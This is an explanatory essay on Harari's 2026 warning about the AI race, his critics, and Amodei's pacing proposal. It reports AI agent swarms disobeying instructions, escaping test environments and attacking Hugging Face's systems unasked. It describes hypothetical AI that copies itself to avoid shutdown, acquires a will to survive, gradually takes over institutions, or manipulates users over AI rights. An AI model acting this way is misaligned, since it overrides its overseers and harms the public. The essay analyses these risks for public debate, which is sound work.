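# Yuval Noah Harari's October 2026 warning in Taiwan about the AI race

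## What Harari said in Taiwan, and the background to it

In October 2026 the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a keynote talk by video to the Global Views Summit in Taiwan. He spoke about the race among companies and governments to build ever more capable artificial intelligence (AI). He said AI could surpass human beings within years, and within a decade at most. He called the race close to mad and said nobody was slowing it. He warned that humanity could lose control of the world and of its own future.

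No transcript or press report of the talk has surfaced, so this account rests on a short summary. The claims above follow the summary's order and paraphrase Harari. The summary omits the exact day, the summit's theme and the make-up of the audience. However, Harari had been giving much the same warning elsewhere, and reporters recorded some of those versions.

The closest match is an interview with *The Economist* from the summer of 2026. The magazine's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked Harari about Elon Musk's forecast that in ten years AI will be far beyond people, the world will be extraordinarily rich, and humans will have little control over it. InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says Harari accepted two of the three predictions. He said that on present trends AI will quite probably surpass us intellectually within ten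 years and take control as a result, but he did not accept that this is inevitable.

In the summer, Harari thought ten years quite probable, but the summary of his October talk in Taiwan gives ten years as the outer limit. He may have hardened his view in between, or the summary may have left out a hedge.

Accounts of the interview also differ on control. A Chinese version, DoNews' *赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧* (2026), reports him predicting that if the race keeps accelerating, AI will take over a great many fields within ten years and people will depend on it more and more. The other outlet's version, in which AI takes control, is much stronger. This difference between two accounts of one conversation is a reason to treat the summary of the Taiwan talk cautiously on this point. Both outlets report him saying that people are still in charge in 2026 and that what happens next depends on what they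 do.

Harari made the same argument in London on 5 October, in a public conversation with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *哈拉瑞倫敦談AI*, reported that he said the public still has time to compare different ways of developing AI and choose among them politically, and that he ranked loss of control to a stronger AI among the serious risks. The Nerve published extracts in *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), under a headline quoting him: "Fascism isn't the worst-case scenario. Fascism is still human."

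Harari had also criticized the race before. A year earlier, according to the Shanghai government's *AI requires compassion, not just speed, historian warns* (2025), he urged countries to build commitments that others could verify instead of competing over who is faster. So he had already made the plea to a Chinese audience, which matters because the warning only works if both sides hear it.

### The host

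The summit shares its name with *Global Views Monthly* (遠見雜誌), a Taiwanese business and current-affairs magazine. The economist Kao Hsi-chun (高希均) founded both the magazine and the book publisher Commonwealth Publishing (天下文化), as 台灣產經新聞網's obituary *紀念高希均博士* (2026) recounts. The two still form one group. Kao died on 6 August 2026, aged 90. More than 700 guests, including Taiwan's president Lai Ching-te, attended a memorial service in September, according to 李's *遠見天下文化創辦人高希均辭世今辦追思會 賴清德到場頒贈褒揚令* (2026).

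Commonwealth is also Harari's publisher in Taiwan. In April 2026 it ran an article under his name about how AI gains influence inside large organisations. The summit's name suggests, but does not prove, that the magazine runs it. If so, Harari was the guest of the group that sells his books, which would help explain why he was on the programme but has no bearing on whether he was right.

### Who Harari is

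Harari, born in Israel in 1976, took his doctorate at Oxford in 2002 and lectures at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, according to Big Think's *Yuval Noah Harari*. His field was medieval and early modern military history, including knights, castles and the gunpowder revolution, according to the introduction to a lecture he later gave at Oxford in 新浪网's *尤瓦尔·赫拉利最新演讲* (2026). He became famous for writing much broader history. *Sapiens* covers the whole human species, and *Nexus* covers information networks from the Stone Age to AI. His books have sold over 50 million copies in 65 languages, according to LawZero's *Yuval Noah Harari*. He and his husband, Itzik Yahav, co-founded Sapienship, a company that campaigns for global responsibility through research and storytelling.

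Harari is not an AI researcher, and his three claims don't all depend equally on his expertise. He has no special authority on how soon AI will surpass people, and in the *Economist* interview he was agreeing with Musk's forecast rather than making his own. He has more to offer on why rivals who fear the same disaster still can't bring themselves to stop, because he has spent years studying the history of war.

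Harari is also involved with organisations that work on AI safety and existential risk. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio set up to work on safer AI, lists him on its team pages. In 2024 he became a research fellow at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose researchers study dangers that could end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. His talk there was mostly about avoiding a global war, according to CSER's *Disruption, Democracy & the Global Order* (2024). He argued that without peace, humanity would lack the resources and wisdom to deal with the other existential risks. Anyone who holds that view has an obvious reason to worry about a race between great powers.

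### The terms

The *AI race* is the competition among companies and states to build the most capable AI first. For example, a company that hears that a rival will soon release a stronger model might move its own launch forward by a month and cut its safety tests short to meet the new date.

They are racing to build *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Google's strongest Gemini model is an example, while a frontier model from 2024 no longer counts as one. An AI model is a program that has learned from huge quantities of text and other data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote by hand. It is general-purpose if the same model can draft a contract, find a bug in software and explain a blood test.

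An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. 林 imagines a shop that asks an AI to handle customers' messages. An AI that only drafts replies for staff to send is a writing aid, but one that reads the complaint, looks up the order, decides what is fair and sends the refund is an agent. The shopkeeper then has to worry that it will promise refunds nobody authorised.

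Harari uses "agent" more loosely than engineers do. According to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he argued at Davos in January 2026 that AI as such is an agent and not merely a tool, because it can learn, make decisions and create things independently. The engineers' sense is narrower and easier to apply, since one can check what a given system can do.

*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A single system that outdid the best chemists, trial lawyers and military planners at their own jobs would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster falls well short because it can only play chess. Musk's forecast of AI far more capable than people comes close to this definition. Harari's claim that AI will surpass us could come true at a much lower level of ability. Much of the argument about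 dates depends on which level people have in mind.

*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the AI systems that shape their affairs. Suppose a country runs its electricity grid with AI and its engineers find the system making dangerous choices. They might be unable to switch it off because it has copied itself to other computers. They could also lose control without any resistance from the AI, if nobody left on the staff knows how to run the grid without it.

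Smaller failures of control were already in the news. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) pointed to reports that September of large groups of AI agents disobeying instructions, escaping from test environments, seizing control of internal systems and hacking companies. Chris Hyams, who used to run the jobs site Indeed, is not a neutral source, since he sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails. The incidents he cites were lapses involving particular systems, and they don't establish on their own the lasting condition Harari has in mind.

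### Who was racing, and why Taiwan

There were two AI races in October 2026, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) draws this distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* and calls both races barely controlled. He wrote in June that no government regulated either in any meaningful sense, and that the only constraints left were financial and physical.

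The American companies in the race include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, and they compete with Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. InternetUA reported that early that June, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the AI chiefs of Microsoft and Meta signed a joint letter asking the US Congress to tighten controls on orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, so that nobody could use AI to make a dangerous pathogen. They evidently take some of the dangers seriously, but the controls they asked for would apply to the trade in genetic material and would not slow their own work.

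Harari was joining a debate about AI that was already prominent. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly resigned, warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Late that month, President Trump was due to host Xi Jinping at the White House to discuss AI policy, with the leaders of the biggest AI companies also present. Hyams published his piece that week, arguing that the two governments should treat safety as a shared priority.

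Ferguson's point about physical constraints makes the warning especially relevant in Taiwan. Training and running a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Factories in Taiwan, above all those of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), make most of the advanced ones, including those that American companies design. If money and hardware are the only limits on the race, much of the hardware limit depends on Taiwan. China claims the island as its territory, so the contest between the superpowers is also about Taiwan's survival.

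Taiwan's economy was doing very well out of AI. President Lai told a semiconductor forum on 1 September that Taiwan could make the world's most advanced wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, and that a world of fast-moving AI needed partners it could trust (林, 2026, *賴清德：台灣半導體實力正在世界各地形成新的產業連結*). Forecasts for Taiwan's economic growth in 2026 ran as high as 11.05%, a rate rich economies rarely reach. 三立新聞網's *經濟榮景屢創紀錄！自信展現台灣定位 賴清德國慶演說「三重點」搶先看* (2026) attributed the growth to the boom in AI and semiconductors. Lai was preparing his 10 October National Day speech, about how to turn the gains into welfare policy.

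So Harari was describing the AI race as close to mad in a country that was getting rich from it. It is unknown whether he mentioned the chips, but his listeners would hardly have needed reminding. Any serious attempt to slow the race would probably have to involve Taiwan's chip factories.

### What can be tested

Much of the talk was a judgement about how people ought to behave, and evidence won't settle that. Three of his claims are different.

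One claim is that AI will surpass humans within a decade. Readers can compare this forecast with what AI systems already do, how fast they have been improving, and what other forecasters expect. But no one can judge it right or wrong without a definition of "surpass."

Harari's statement that nobody is slowing down is a factual claim about the world in October 2026. He presumably meant that no one has slowed the race as a whole, which could still be true if one company paused while its rivals carried on. Taken literally, the statement would be false if even a single laboratory or government had deliberately held back.

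The claim that humanity could lose control is the hardest to assess, because he said "could". Hardly anyone can prove it is impossible, so the useful questions are how likely it is and how it would happen. Harari's warning also depends mostly on this claim. If people can reliably control systems cleverer than themselves, AI that surpasses us by 2036 might be very good news, and a race to build it would look much less mad.

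## Harari's case against the race

Harari has explained why he thinks people could lose control to audiences in Tokyo, Beijing, Davos, Manila and London, usually presenting only part of his argument at a time. In outline, he argues that AI can make decisions and invent things for itself. People run their societies through words and paperwork, and AI is becoming better than they are at both, so it could gain power without violence. He says the companies building it see the danger but won't slow down because they don't trust one another. He thinks they could still choose to slow down, and he has some proposals.

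### Agents and tools

A tool can be very dangerous, but a person has to decide what to do with it. Harari gave the Spanish newspaper El País two examples in Lisbon in July 2026, in Jiménez Barca's *AI could be a great manipulative psychopath* (2026). People decide whether to use a knife for salad or murder, and whether to use nuclear energy to light a city or destroy it. An AI weapon on a drone, however, could pick which building to hit, and it might also invent another weapon that nobody had thought of. His standard example of machine invention is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016 with a style of play new to humans.

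In *The next 50 years*, a long public conversation from mid-2026, Harari used older technologies as examples. He said Gutenberg's printing press couldn't choose between the Bible and the Quran or invent the radio, and the atom bomb couldn't choose Hiroshima or design the hydrogen bomb. He also argued that investors are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI because they expect it to act by itself, and that they will have wasted the money if it stays a tool. This is a good reply to anyone in the industry who calls AI just a tool, although it is evidence only of what investors expect.

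AlphaGo shows that an inventive system can still have limited agency, with a lot of freedom in how it reaches a goal but none in choosing the goal. The program found moves that no human had taught it, but its makers picked the game and defined what counted as winning, and it never decided to do anything other than play Go.

Some of Harari's conclusions depend on the second kind of freedom. In Davos he told a story, part myth and part history, about Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. They won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and took it over. Harari said leaders who want AI to fight their wars forget that it could do the same. But the Anglo-Saxons were already capable of wanting land when Vortigern hired them, while an AI would have to acquire such a desire somehow. According to Digital Watch's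 transcript, Harari said the last four years had shown that AI agents can "acquire the will to survive". He mentioned no study or incident to support this claim, though it needs evidence more than any other step in his argument.

Harari has a better version of the argument, which doesn't assume that AI has a will to survive or wants things the way a mercenary does. It requires only a badly chosen goal and enough power to do damage with it. Peking University's *Boom or doom* (2025) reports that he told students AI is effective because it has goals, whether or not it has feelings. A self-driving car whose only goal is to reach its destination might ignore the pedestrians in its way. A social media algorithm with the goal of keeping users engaged spreads hatred and fear because they hold people's attention.

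Harari also assumes too quickly that humans couldn't control a more intelligent AI. In *The next 50 years*, he says Silicon Valley promises to create a god that will be our slave, which makes no sense to him because a god wouldn't stay a slave. In London he said there was no known case of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. "Chickens don't control humans," The Nerve quotes him as saying. But this comparison leaves out that AI developers design their systems and can test early versions and discard the ones that misbehave, which chickens never could do with humans. Those abilities may not be enough to keep AI under control.

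### Power through paperwork

The journalist Ezra Klein, introducing a conversation with Harari, said that Harari's books have one major topic, cooperation (Klein (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion*). Harari's argument about AI extends this theme. An army needs weapons, but somebody must first use words to persuade thousands of strangers to fight on the same side. Banks, courts, churches and stock markets also run on words and records. If AI comes to handle words better than we do, Harari argues, it could take over the institutions we use to run the world.

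He therefore doesn't expect killer robots. In *The next 50 years* he calls AI a "bureaucratic native", meaning that it works easily with the rules and records that most people find tedious. No one can remember all the laws of a country or follow every transaction in a market. He says humans are bad at finance but better at it than horses, so we have had no competition until now.

Harari expects finance to change early because it consists purely of information, as he says in iTiger's *'Sapiens' Author Yuval Noah Harari on the Promise and Peril of AI*, a repost of his *Wall Street Journal* interview.

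Suppose a mid-sized bank starts using an AI to sort applications for small-business loans. At first the loan officers read its recommendations and overrule the ones they disagree with. After two years the bank finds that the loans the officers picked default more often than the ones the AI picked. It asks the officers to justify every disagreement in writing, and most stop disagreeing. When officers retire, the bank doesn't replace them. It lets the AI draft the loan contracts, then set the interest rates, and then decide which late payers get another month. Rival banks do the same because they can't match its costs otherwise.

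Ten years later, a bakery can't get credit from any bank in town, and no branch manager can explain why. The bank could switch the system off in principle, but it has four loan officers left and 60,000 open loans. Nobody seized control, and every decision along the way was sensible, but together those decisions left an AI to decide which small businesses survive.

Harari tells a similar story about a whole country. In the version of his *Economist* interview that DoNews published, the markets crash and advisers run to the president, but they don't know the cause. The AI tells them what to do, and they can only trust it because they don't understand its reasons. He compares people in this position to cows, which have no idea what a stock is. Research on "gradual disempowerment" studies this kind of slow loss of influence, which can happen without any AI rebelling.

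Harari thinks the handover has already happened in the news. Lenin edited the newspaper *Iskra* before he ruled Russia, and Mussolini edited *Il Popolo d'Italia* before he ruled Italy. Editors had power because they chose what millions of people would talk about the next day. He says the most important editors now are nameless algorithms that choose what people see on X, TikTok and Instagram.

Harari also gives the example of war, where officers used to spend days choosing bombing targets and, he says, AI now does it in seconds. According to Keio University X Dignity Center's *【Event Report】 Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), one person told him that a human analyst goes over all the information afterwards, and another said the check takes 30 seconds at most. If the second person is right, a human still approves each strike but hardly decides anything. The evidence is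 weak, though, because both people are unnamed and their accounts disagree.

The news example also has a problem. A ranking algorithm promotes whatever the company sets it to promote, and the company can change that setting, so the algorithm's power may just be the company's. Harari seems to accept that the company has this control. At Keio he said that a company should be held accountable if it intentionally pushes hateful conspiracy theories to millions of people for money, which makes most sense if people at the company are still in charge.

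The same difficulty comes up when he talks about empires. In *The next 50 years* he warns that America or China could sell other countries the AI that runs their armies and ministries, and keep a switch at home that turns it off. No Roman emperor could disable the swords that merchants had sold to the Goths. This is a serious worry for a small country. But if Washington can switch everything off, some humans have an enormous amount of control. A few people having too much power is a different danger from nobody having it, and Harari moves between the two rather freely. The first could lead to the second if the people with the switch came to depend on the system so heavily that they never dared to turn it off, as in the example of the bank with four loan officers.

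He also qualifies his own argument in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, where he says dictatorships are far more vulnerable to an AI takeover than democracies. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and big companies. That is reassuring as long as these institutions stay independent of one another. If judges' clerks, governors' budget offices and newsrooms all rely on the same two or three models, the AI would face fewer separate obstacles than it appears.

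### The trust paradox

At Keio University in Tokyo on 16 March 2025, Harari said he asks two questions of people at leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu.

Harari first asks the people developing superintelligent AI why they are rushing. Some tell him that they would like to slow down but can't, because their competitors would win and the most ruthless would rule the world. He then asks whether they can trust the AI they are developing, and they say yes. According to the Keio University X Dignity Center, he finds this absurd, because the same people who say they can't trust other humans think they can trust an AI. Humans have had thousands of years of practice at trusting each other, and we now rely on strangers on the other side of the world to make our food and medicine. We have no such practice with superintelligence, and no idea what would happen once many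 such systems were interacting with one another and with millions of people.

The paradox may be what Harari called close to mad in Taiwan, since it is one of his main explanations for why the race goes on, but the summary of that talk applies the phrase to the race. A July 2026 post on the Taiwanese blog 飛虎行空 describes the paradox as being on the edge of madness, but the post is summarising the Keio talk, which it misdates to late May 2025. Keio's own account of the exchange has no such phrase.

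It's less clear that developers have the trust Harari describes. He was reporting private conversations and didn't name the speakers, and some developers are more guarded in public. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke together in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said the world after human-level AI would be "uncharted territory". Amodei said there was a risk, which people could address if they worked together and learned through science how to control the technology, according to the World Economic Forum's podcast transcript. He was expressing confidence in future safety work rather than trust in the AI.

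Musk comes closer to what Harari describes. In his own *Economist* interview that July, which Cockatoo transcribed, he said an AI with the right character, including curiosity, would "foster humanity". Even with that condition, he is putting a lot of faith in something nobody has met. But he doesn't fit the other half of the paradox, because he apparently trusts other humans at least somewhat. According to the magazine's description of the interview, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he proposed that rival laboratories review each other's frontier models and believes the industry's bosses can still work together.

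A developer could also distrust both its rivals and the AI and keep racing without contradiction. A developer that is sure somebody else will build superintelligence may prefer to build it first, even though it finds the prospect frightening. This is a question for the game theory of trust.

Even so, the companies are acting as if someone will work out how to control AI in time. Most of the people who would be harmed if that gamble fails have no say in it. This part of Harari's complaint is valid even if no developer trusts AI.

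### The reply to Musk, and 2028

Harari answered Musk's forecast in *The Economist* in August 2026, objecting mainly to the claim that it was inevitable. In the Russian translation, InoSMI's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), he mocks the idea that the richest man in the world, who runs one of the biggest AI companies, can do nothing about it. He calls inevitability an irresponsible story. In the Chinese version, he likewise says that the people driving the AI revolution use this story to lighten their own responsibility.

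He also accused Musk of not taking the forecast seriously. Musk expects AI to take over within ten years, yet he worries that Muslim immigration will cause a civil war in Britain in twenty. He also wants to save money by cutting aid to Africa, even though he expects money to disappear. Harari agrees that money will disappear, because he thinks AI will have taken over the financial system by then, but he can't see why anyone who believed this would try to save money.

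It's a funny argument and partly fair, but people reasonably prepare for more than one future. Musk's wording was also milder than "inevitable". When the interviewer asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years, he said he thought they were unlikely to be. Harari holds nearly the same view, that a takeover is quite probable on present trends. They disagree about whether anybody should try to change the trend. According to a summary of the interview on the Taiwanese site 鉅亨網, Harari urged Americans to ask politicians before the midterm elections whether they would slow the race, and how they would stop companies selling AI companions to children.

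He also gave a nearer date, saying that by 2028 "we could have crossed some critical thresholds" (translated from the quotation in the headline of El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial*, 2026). InoSMI summarized this as a claim that humanity could lose control of AI as early as 2028, which is much stronger. The direct quotation is safer to rely on, but it doesn't specify the thresholds, so it will be hard to say in 2028 whether he was right.

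The year 2028 had come up before, in a 2023 debate between Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads Microsoft's AI work. According to VoiceTube's captions, the moderator asked what the world would look like in 2028 because Suleyman had written that AI might plausibly reach human-level ability at a range of things within three to five years.

Harari has given different answers about how much time people have left to act. When Maria Ressa asked him in London on 5 October, he said "Nobody has any idea." In Taiwan the same month, he said a decade at most. The two answers are compatible if a decade is only the outer limit, but the difference is a reason to treat that figure with caution.

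### What he wants done

Harari wants companies to use existing AI in medicine, transport and schools and not to race to superintelligence, a project he called "almost religious". He and Ressa took the same slogan to the Social Good Summit in Manila, according to Kiripost's *Manila Summit Warns Against Race to Superintelligence* (2026). At Keio he said he opposes the race because humans, though very adaptable, need time to adapt. When Ressa asked him in London whether AI development should stop or pause, he said this was "obviously not what we advocate", since AI can do a lot of good in those fields.

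The line between useful AI and the dangerous kind is hard to draw because the same companies make both, often by improving the same general-purpose models. A model that gets better at reasoning about a patient's symptoms will probably get better at many other things too. In these talks Harari doesn't say at what point an improvement becomes part of the race.

His more precise demand is that countries refuse to grant AI *legal personhood*. A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, sue in court and so on. Companies are legal persons, and he told the Davos audience that some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India are too. Until now legal personhood was a convenient fiction, because human executives or trustees made the decisions. An AI could soon make them itself, so a company might have a bank account, employees and lawyers but no human in charge.

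Harari argues that an AI executive has no fear of prison. A human chief executive whose company is failing might be tempted to break the law to save it, but would usually prefer bankruptcy to prison. Harari also argues that if the United States recognised AI companies, every other country would have to let them in or cut itself off from part of American finance. AI might also campaign for its own rights. Animals don't know that humans are debating animal rights, but an AI companion could know about the debate over AI rights and use everything it has learned about its user to win it. The OECD's *Yuval Noah Harari Warns of AI Manipulation in Rights and Policy Debates* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents and hazards, describes the risks as speculative.

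Harari's account of what Argentina is doing varies. In *The next 50 years*, he says its government has announced that it will give AI legal personhood. In DoNews' version of the *Economist* interview, he says only that Argentina is considering such a plan.

A ban on AI personhood is probably the most practical of his proposals, because one parliament can pass it without waiting for the others. But it may not achieve much. A company could appoint a human director who signs whatever the AI suggests, just as an analyst can approve a bombing target in 30 seconds. The ban would ensure that somebody is liable, but not that anybody is really in charge, although a director who might go to prison has a good reason to read a document before signing it.

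Harari also wants developers to spend far more on safety. He says they spend about $100 million on making AI more capable for every $1 million on safety, and that nobody would tolerate this in aviation or medicine. He doesn't explain where the ratio comes from, and it would depend a lot on what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, could be counted as safety work or as a way to sell more subscriptions.

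Harari's most fundamental remedy is to rebuild trust between people. At Keio he said that the world's biggest crisis is distrust between humans, not AI, and that this distrust is what makes AI so dangerous. When the university's president asked what he would research if he joined its new centre on human dignity, he said he would study how to build trust, drawing on biology, psychology, economics and the study of chimpanzees.

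Building trust is difficult to fit into Harari's timetable. He says people took thousands of years to learn to trust one another, and he gives them ten years or less before AI takes over. He also said at Keio that the possibility of a global agreement on managing the risks seemed to have "evaporated" since the last US election. His plea in Shanghai for commitments that countries could verify is more promising, because rivals who can check on each other need less trust.

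### His critics, and how his position has moved

In *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision* (2024), a review of *Nexus*, the historian Daniel Immerwahr called Harari "Silicon Valley's ideal of what a chatbot should be", a writer who raids libraries for patterns and reduces history to bullet points. The review's subtitle raises the question of whether such an alarming warning helps anyone avoid the danger. Harari's examples of the chickens, the horses and King Vortigern may make readers sympathise with the review. Harari told his Keio hosts that he deliberately explains the latest academic work in terms a high school student can follow. That's a decent defence of simplifying, but it doesn't show that the simplified version is correct. As for alarm, he told the Peking University audience that pessimism leads to despair and optimism to complacency, and that he tries to be responsible instead.

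Dialektika's *The Philosophical Misdiagnosis of AI by Yuval Noah Harari* starts from the philosopher John Searle's distinction between "weak" AI and "strong" AI, the idea that a machine could genuinely understand things. The essay argues that people should stop treating AI as either a saviour or a destroyer and look at how it extends or challenges human values. Harari can answer the point about understanding, because his argument about goals works even if the machine understands nothing. He also repeatedly praises AI's uses in medicine, so he isn't simply calling it a destroyer.

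His argument is weaker on consciousness. In DoNews' version of the August interview, he says flatly that AI has none. His interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked whether this was too certain, given that scientists don't agree on what consciousness is. He replied that the question is whether something can suffer, but that doesn't tell anyone how to find out. In *The next 50 years*, he says science has no test for consciousness and we don't know whether AI is conscious. His case against the race doesn't depend on whether it is, but his case against rights for AI partly does.

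Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired his Davos session, objected that people still watch the Olympics although machines are faster and stronger than athletes. Perhaps we will go on valuing human authors in the same way. Harari asked her which of two financial advisers she would follow, a human with a life story she could sympathise with or an AI with no feelings and better advice. They could both be right, since plenty of people would pay extra for a novel by a human but very few would for human bookkeeping. Harari's argument is mostly about work like bookkeeping, so Tracey's objection doesn't address most of it.

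Harari answers people who say AI hasn't changed much yet by comparing it to railways. He imagines someone at a London conference in 1835, five years after the line between Liverpool and Manchester opened, dismissing talk of an industrial revolution because trains have been around for ages and nothing has happened. The comparison is an argument against complacency, but it also weakens the case for his deadline, because railways took much longer than ten years to transform the world and governments had time to learn how to regulate them.

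Harari's timetable has shrunk. When he wrote *Homo Deus* (2015), he thought AI might surpass humans in hundreds of years and regarded the subject as philosophical speculation. By March 2025, people at American and Chinese companies were telling him they could have artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person in all areas, within five years or even one. Much of his urgency therefore comes from the forecasts of the developers he criticises.

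The danger he describes has also changed, though less than the dates. In 2023 he worried mainly about stories. He wrote in *The Economist* that AI had "hacked the operating system of our civilisation" by learning to handle language (Harari, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*). In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yuval Noah Harari* he feared that people would be trapped in a world of illusions made by an alien intelligence. That September he called AI an alien threat from California, not outer space, that could wipe us out (Taylor, 2023, *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat*). By 2024 he was making the claim in the title of Gardels' interview, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. In 2026 he talks much more about banks, courts and company law, which gives legislators something specific to work on.

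His demands seem to have become milder even as his deadline came closer. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months the training of models stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. In London in 2026 he said he wasn't advocating a pause. The change may be smaller than it looks, since the letter did not apply to existing AI. He may also have concluded that a pause was politically hopeless.

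Harari has kept talking to the people who build AI. On 18 November, the month after the Taiwan talk, Microsoft magazine The Humanist Review released *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), another conversation between him and Suleyman. They discussed whether far greater intelligence would help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend. Harari had addressed the second possibility earlier in the year, saying that within a decade there might be nobody left who understood finance.

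## Others who want AI slowed or banned

A month before Harari spoke in Taiwan, Amodei (2026), the head of a leading AI company, also called for the race to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He calls this *pacing*. Others who share Harari's alarm think pacing is far too weak and want the law to ban superintelligence.

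### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, so he sees real harm in delaying it. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For years Anthropic responded to the danger of AI by building it carefully and hoping that competitors would copy its safety practices.

He now wants more than that for two reasons. First, he says AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. He thinks this process, called *recursive self-improvement*, could outrun our ability to understand and control the results. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

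Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a more capable swarm that is just as badly aligned could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His date is earlier than Harari's 2028, and he is much more specific about what might happen. But he is describing what a swarm could do, so he wouldn't be proven wrong if no such attack happened in 2027. Even a disaster on that scale would be far less severe than humanity losing its future.

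Harari, Musk, Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and more than 1,000 others signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Amodei says a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone much. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

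He has a point about the laboratory work. But setting up inspections and negotiating with China take years regardless of what the models can do, and a pause in 2023 could have let people start on both.

His first measure is to put outside evaluators inside each frontier company. They would come from organisations such as METR, which tests AI models, and have desks, badges, laptops and roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Without evaluators inside, a rival has no good way to tell whether a company that promised to slow down is doing so. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Its evaluators may publish what they find, according to Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, a blog post written the same day. The company can black out security or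 commercial secrets but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

The second measure is for frontier companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Antitrust law makes this awkward because it exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back what they sell, and a pact among laboratories to delay better models could look like a cartel. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that uncertainty about this already discourages companies from working together on safety, and that the problem is most serious for a joint pause.

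The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's, as far as possible. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranks the possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compares to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to only somewhat fast would take little strategic advantage from each country and could make everyone much safer.

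Amodei says that if the democracies slow down on their own by more than American companies' current lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them.

Eli Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, thinks Amodei's plan is inadequate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he says he believes that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. A modest slowdown among democracies might be enough if alignment takes a year or two of extra work, but if it takes ten years, only a deal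 with China would be.

### What the other bosses agreed to

Three rivals responded to Amodei within nine hours. Their statements were less uniform than *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) suggests. Berkowitz wrote that the day might be remembered as the one when AI changed.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went furthest. In a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. These commitments are separate, because a company can let inspectors watch everything it does and still work as fast as it likes. Altman later explained that progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). That would be very hard to check, since nobody can observe how fast OpenAI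 would have gone otherwise.

Musk wrote "Dario is right" but didn't say about what. That summer he had proposed that competitors get a week or two to review each new model. Berkowitz wrote that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the 2023 letter.

Demis Hassabis said the direction was right and the details needed working through. He had his own plan for a standards body that would develop tests for frontier models in areas relevant to national security. He thought the industry would probably have to pay for it to attract good enough engineers and supply the computing power.

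Mustafa Suleyman endorsed the least. He shared the goal of developing advanced AI safely but objected to Anthropic treating its model Claude as something like a person, which he said makes the risks worse. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators. In her 16 September survey of the industry, Huamani names only Anthropic and OpenAI as having committed to evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown.

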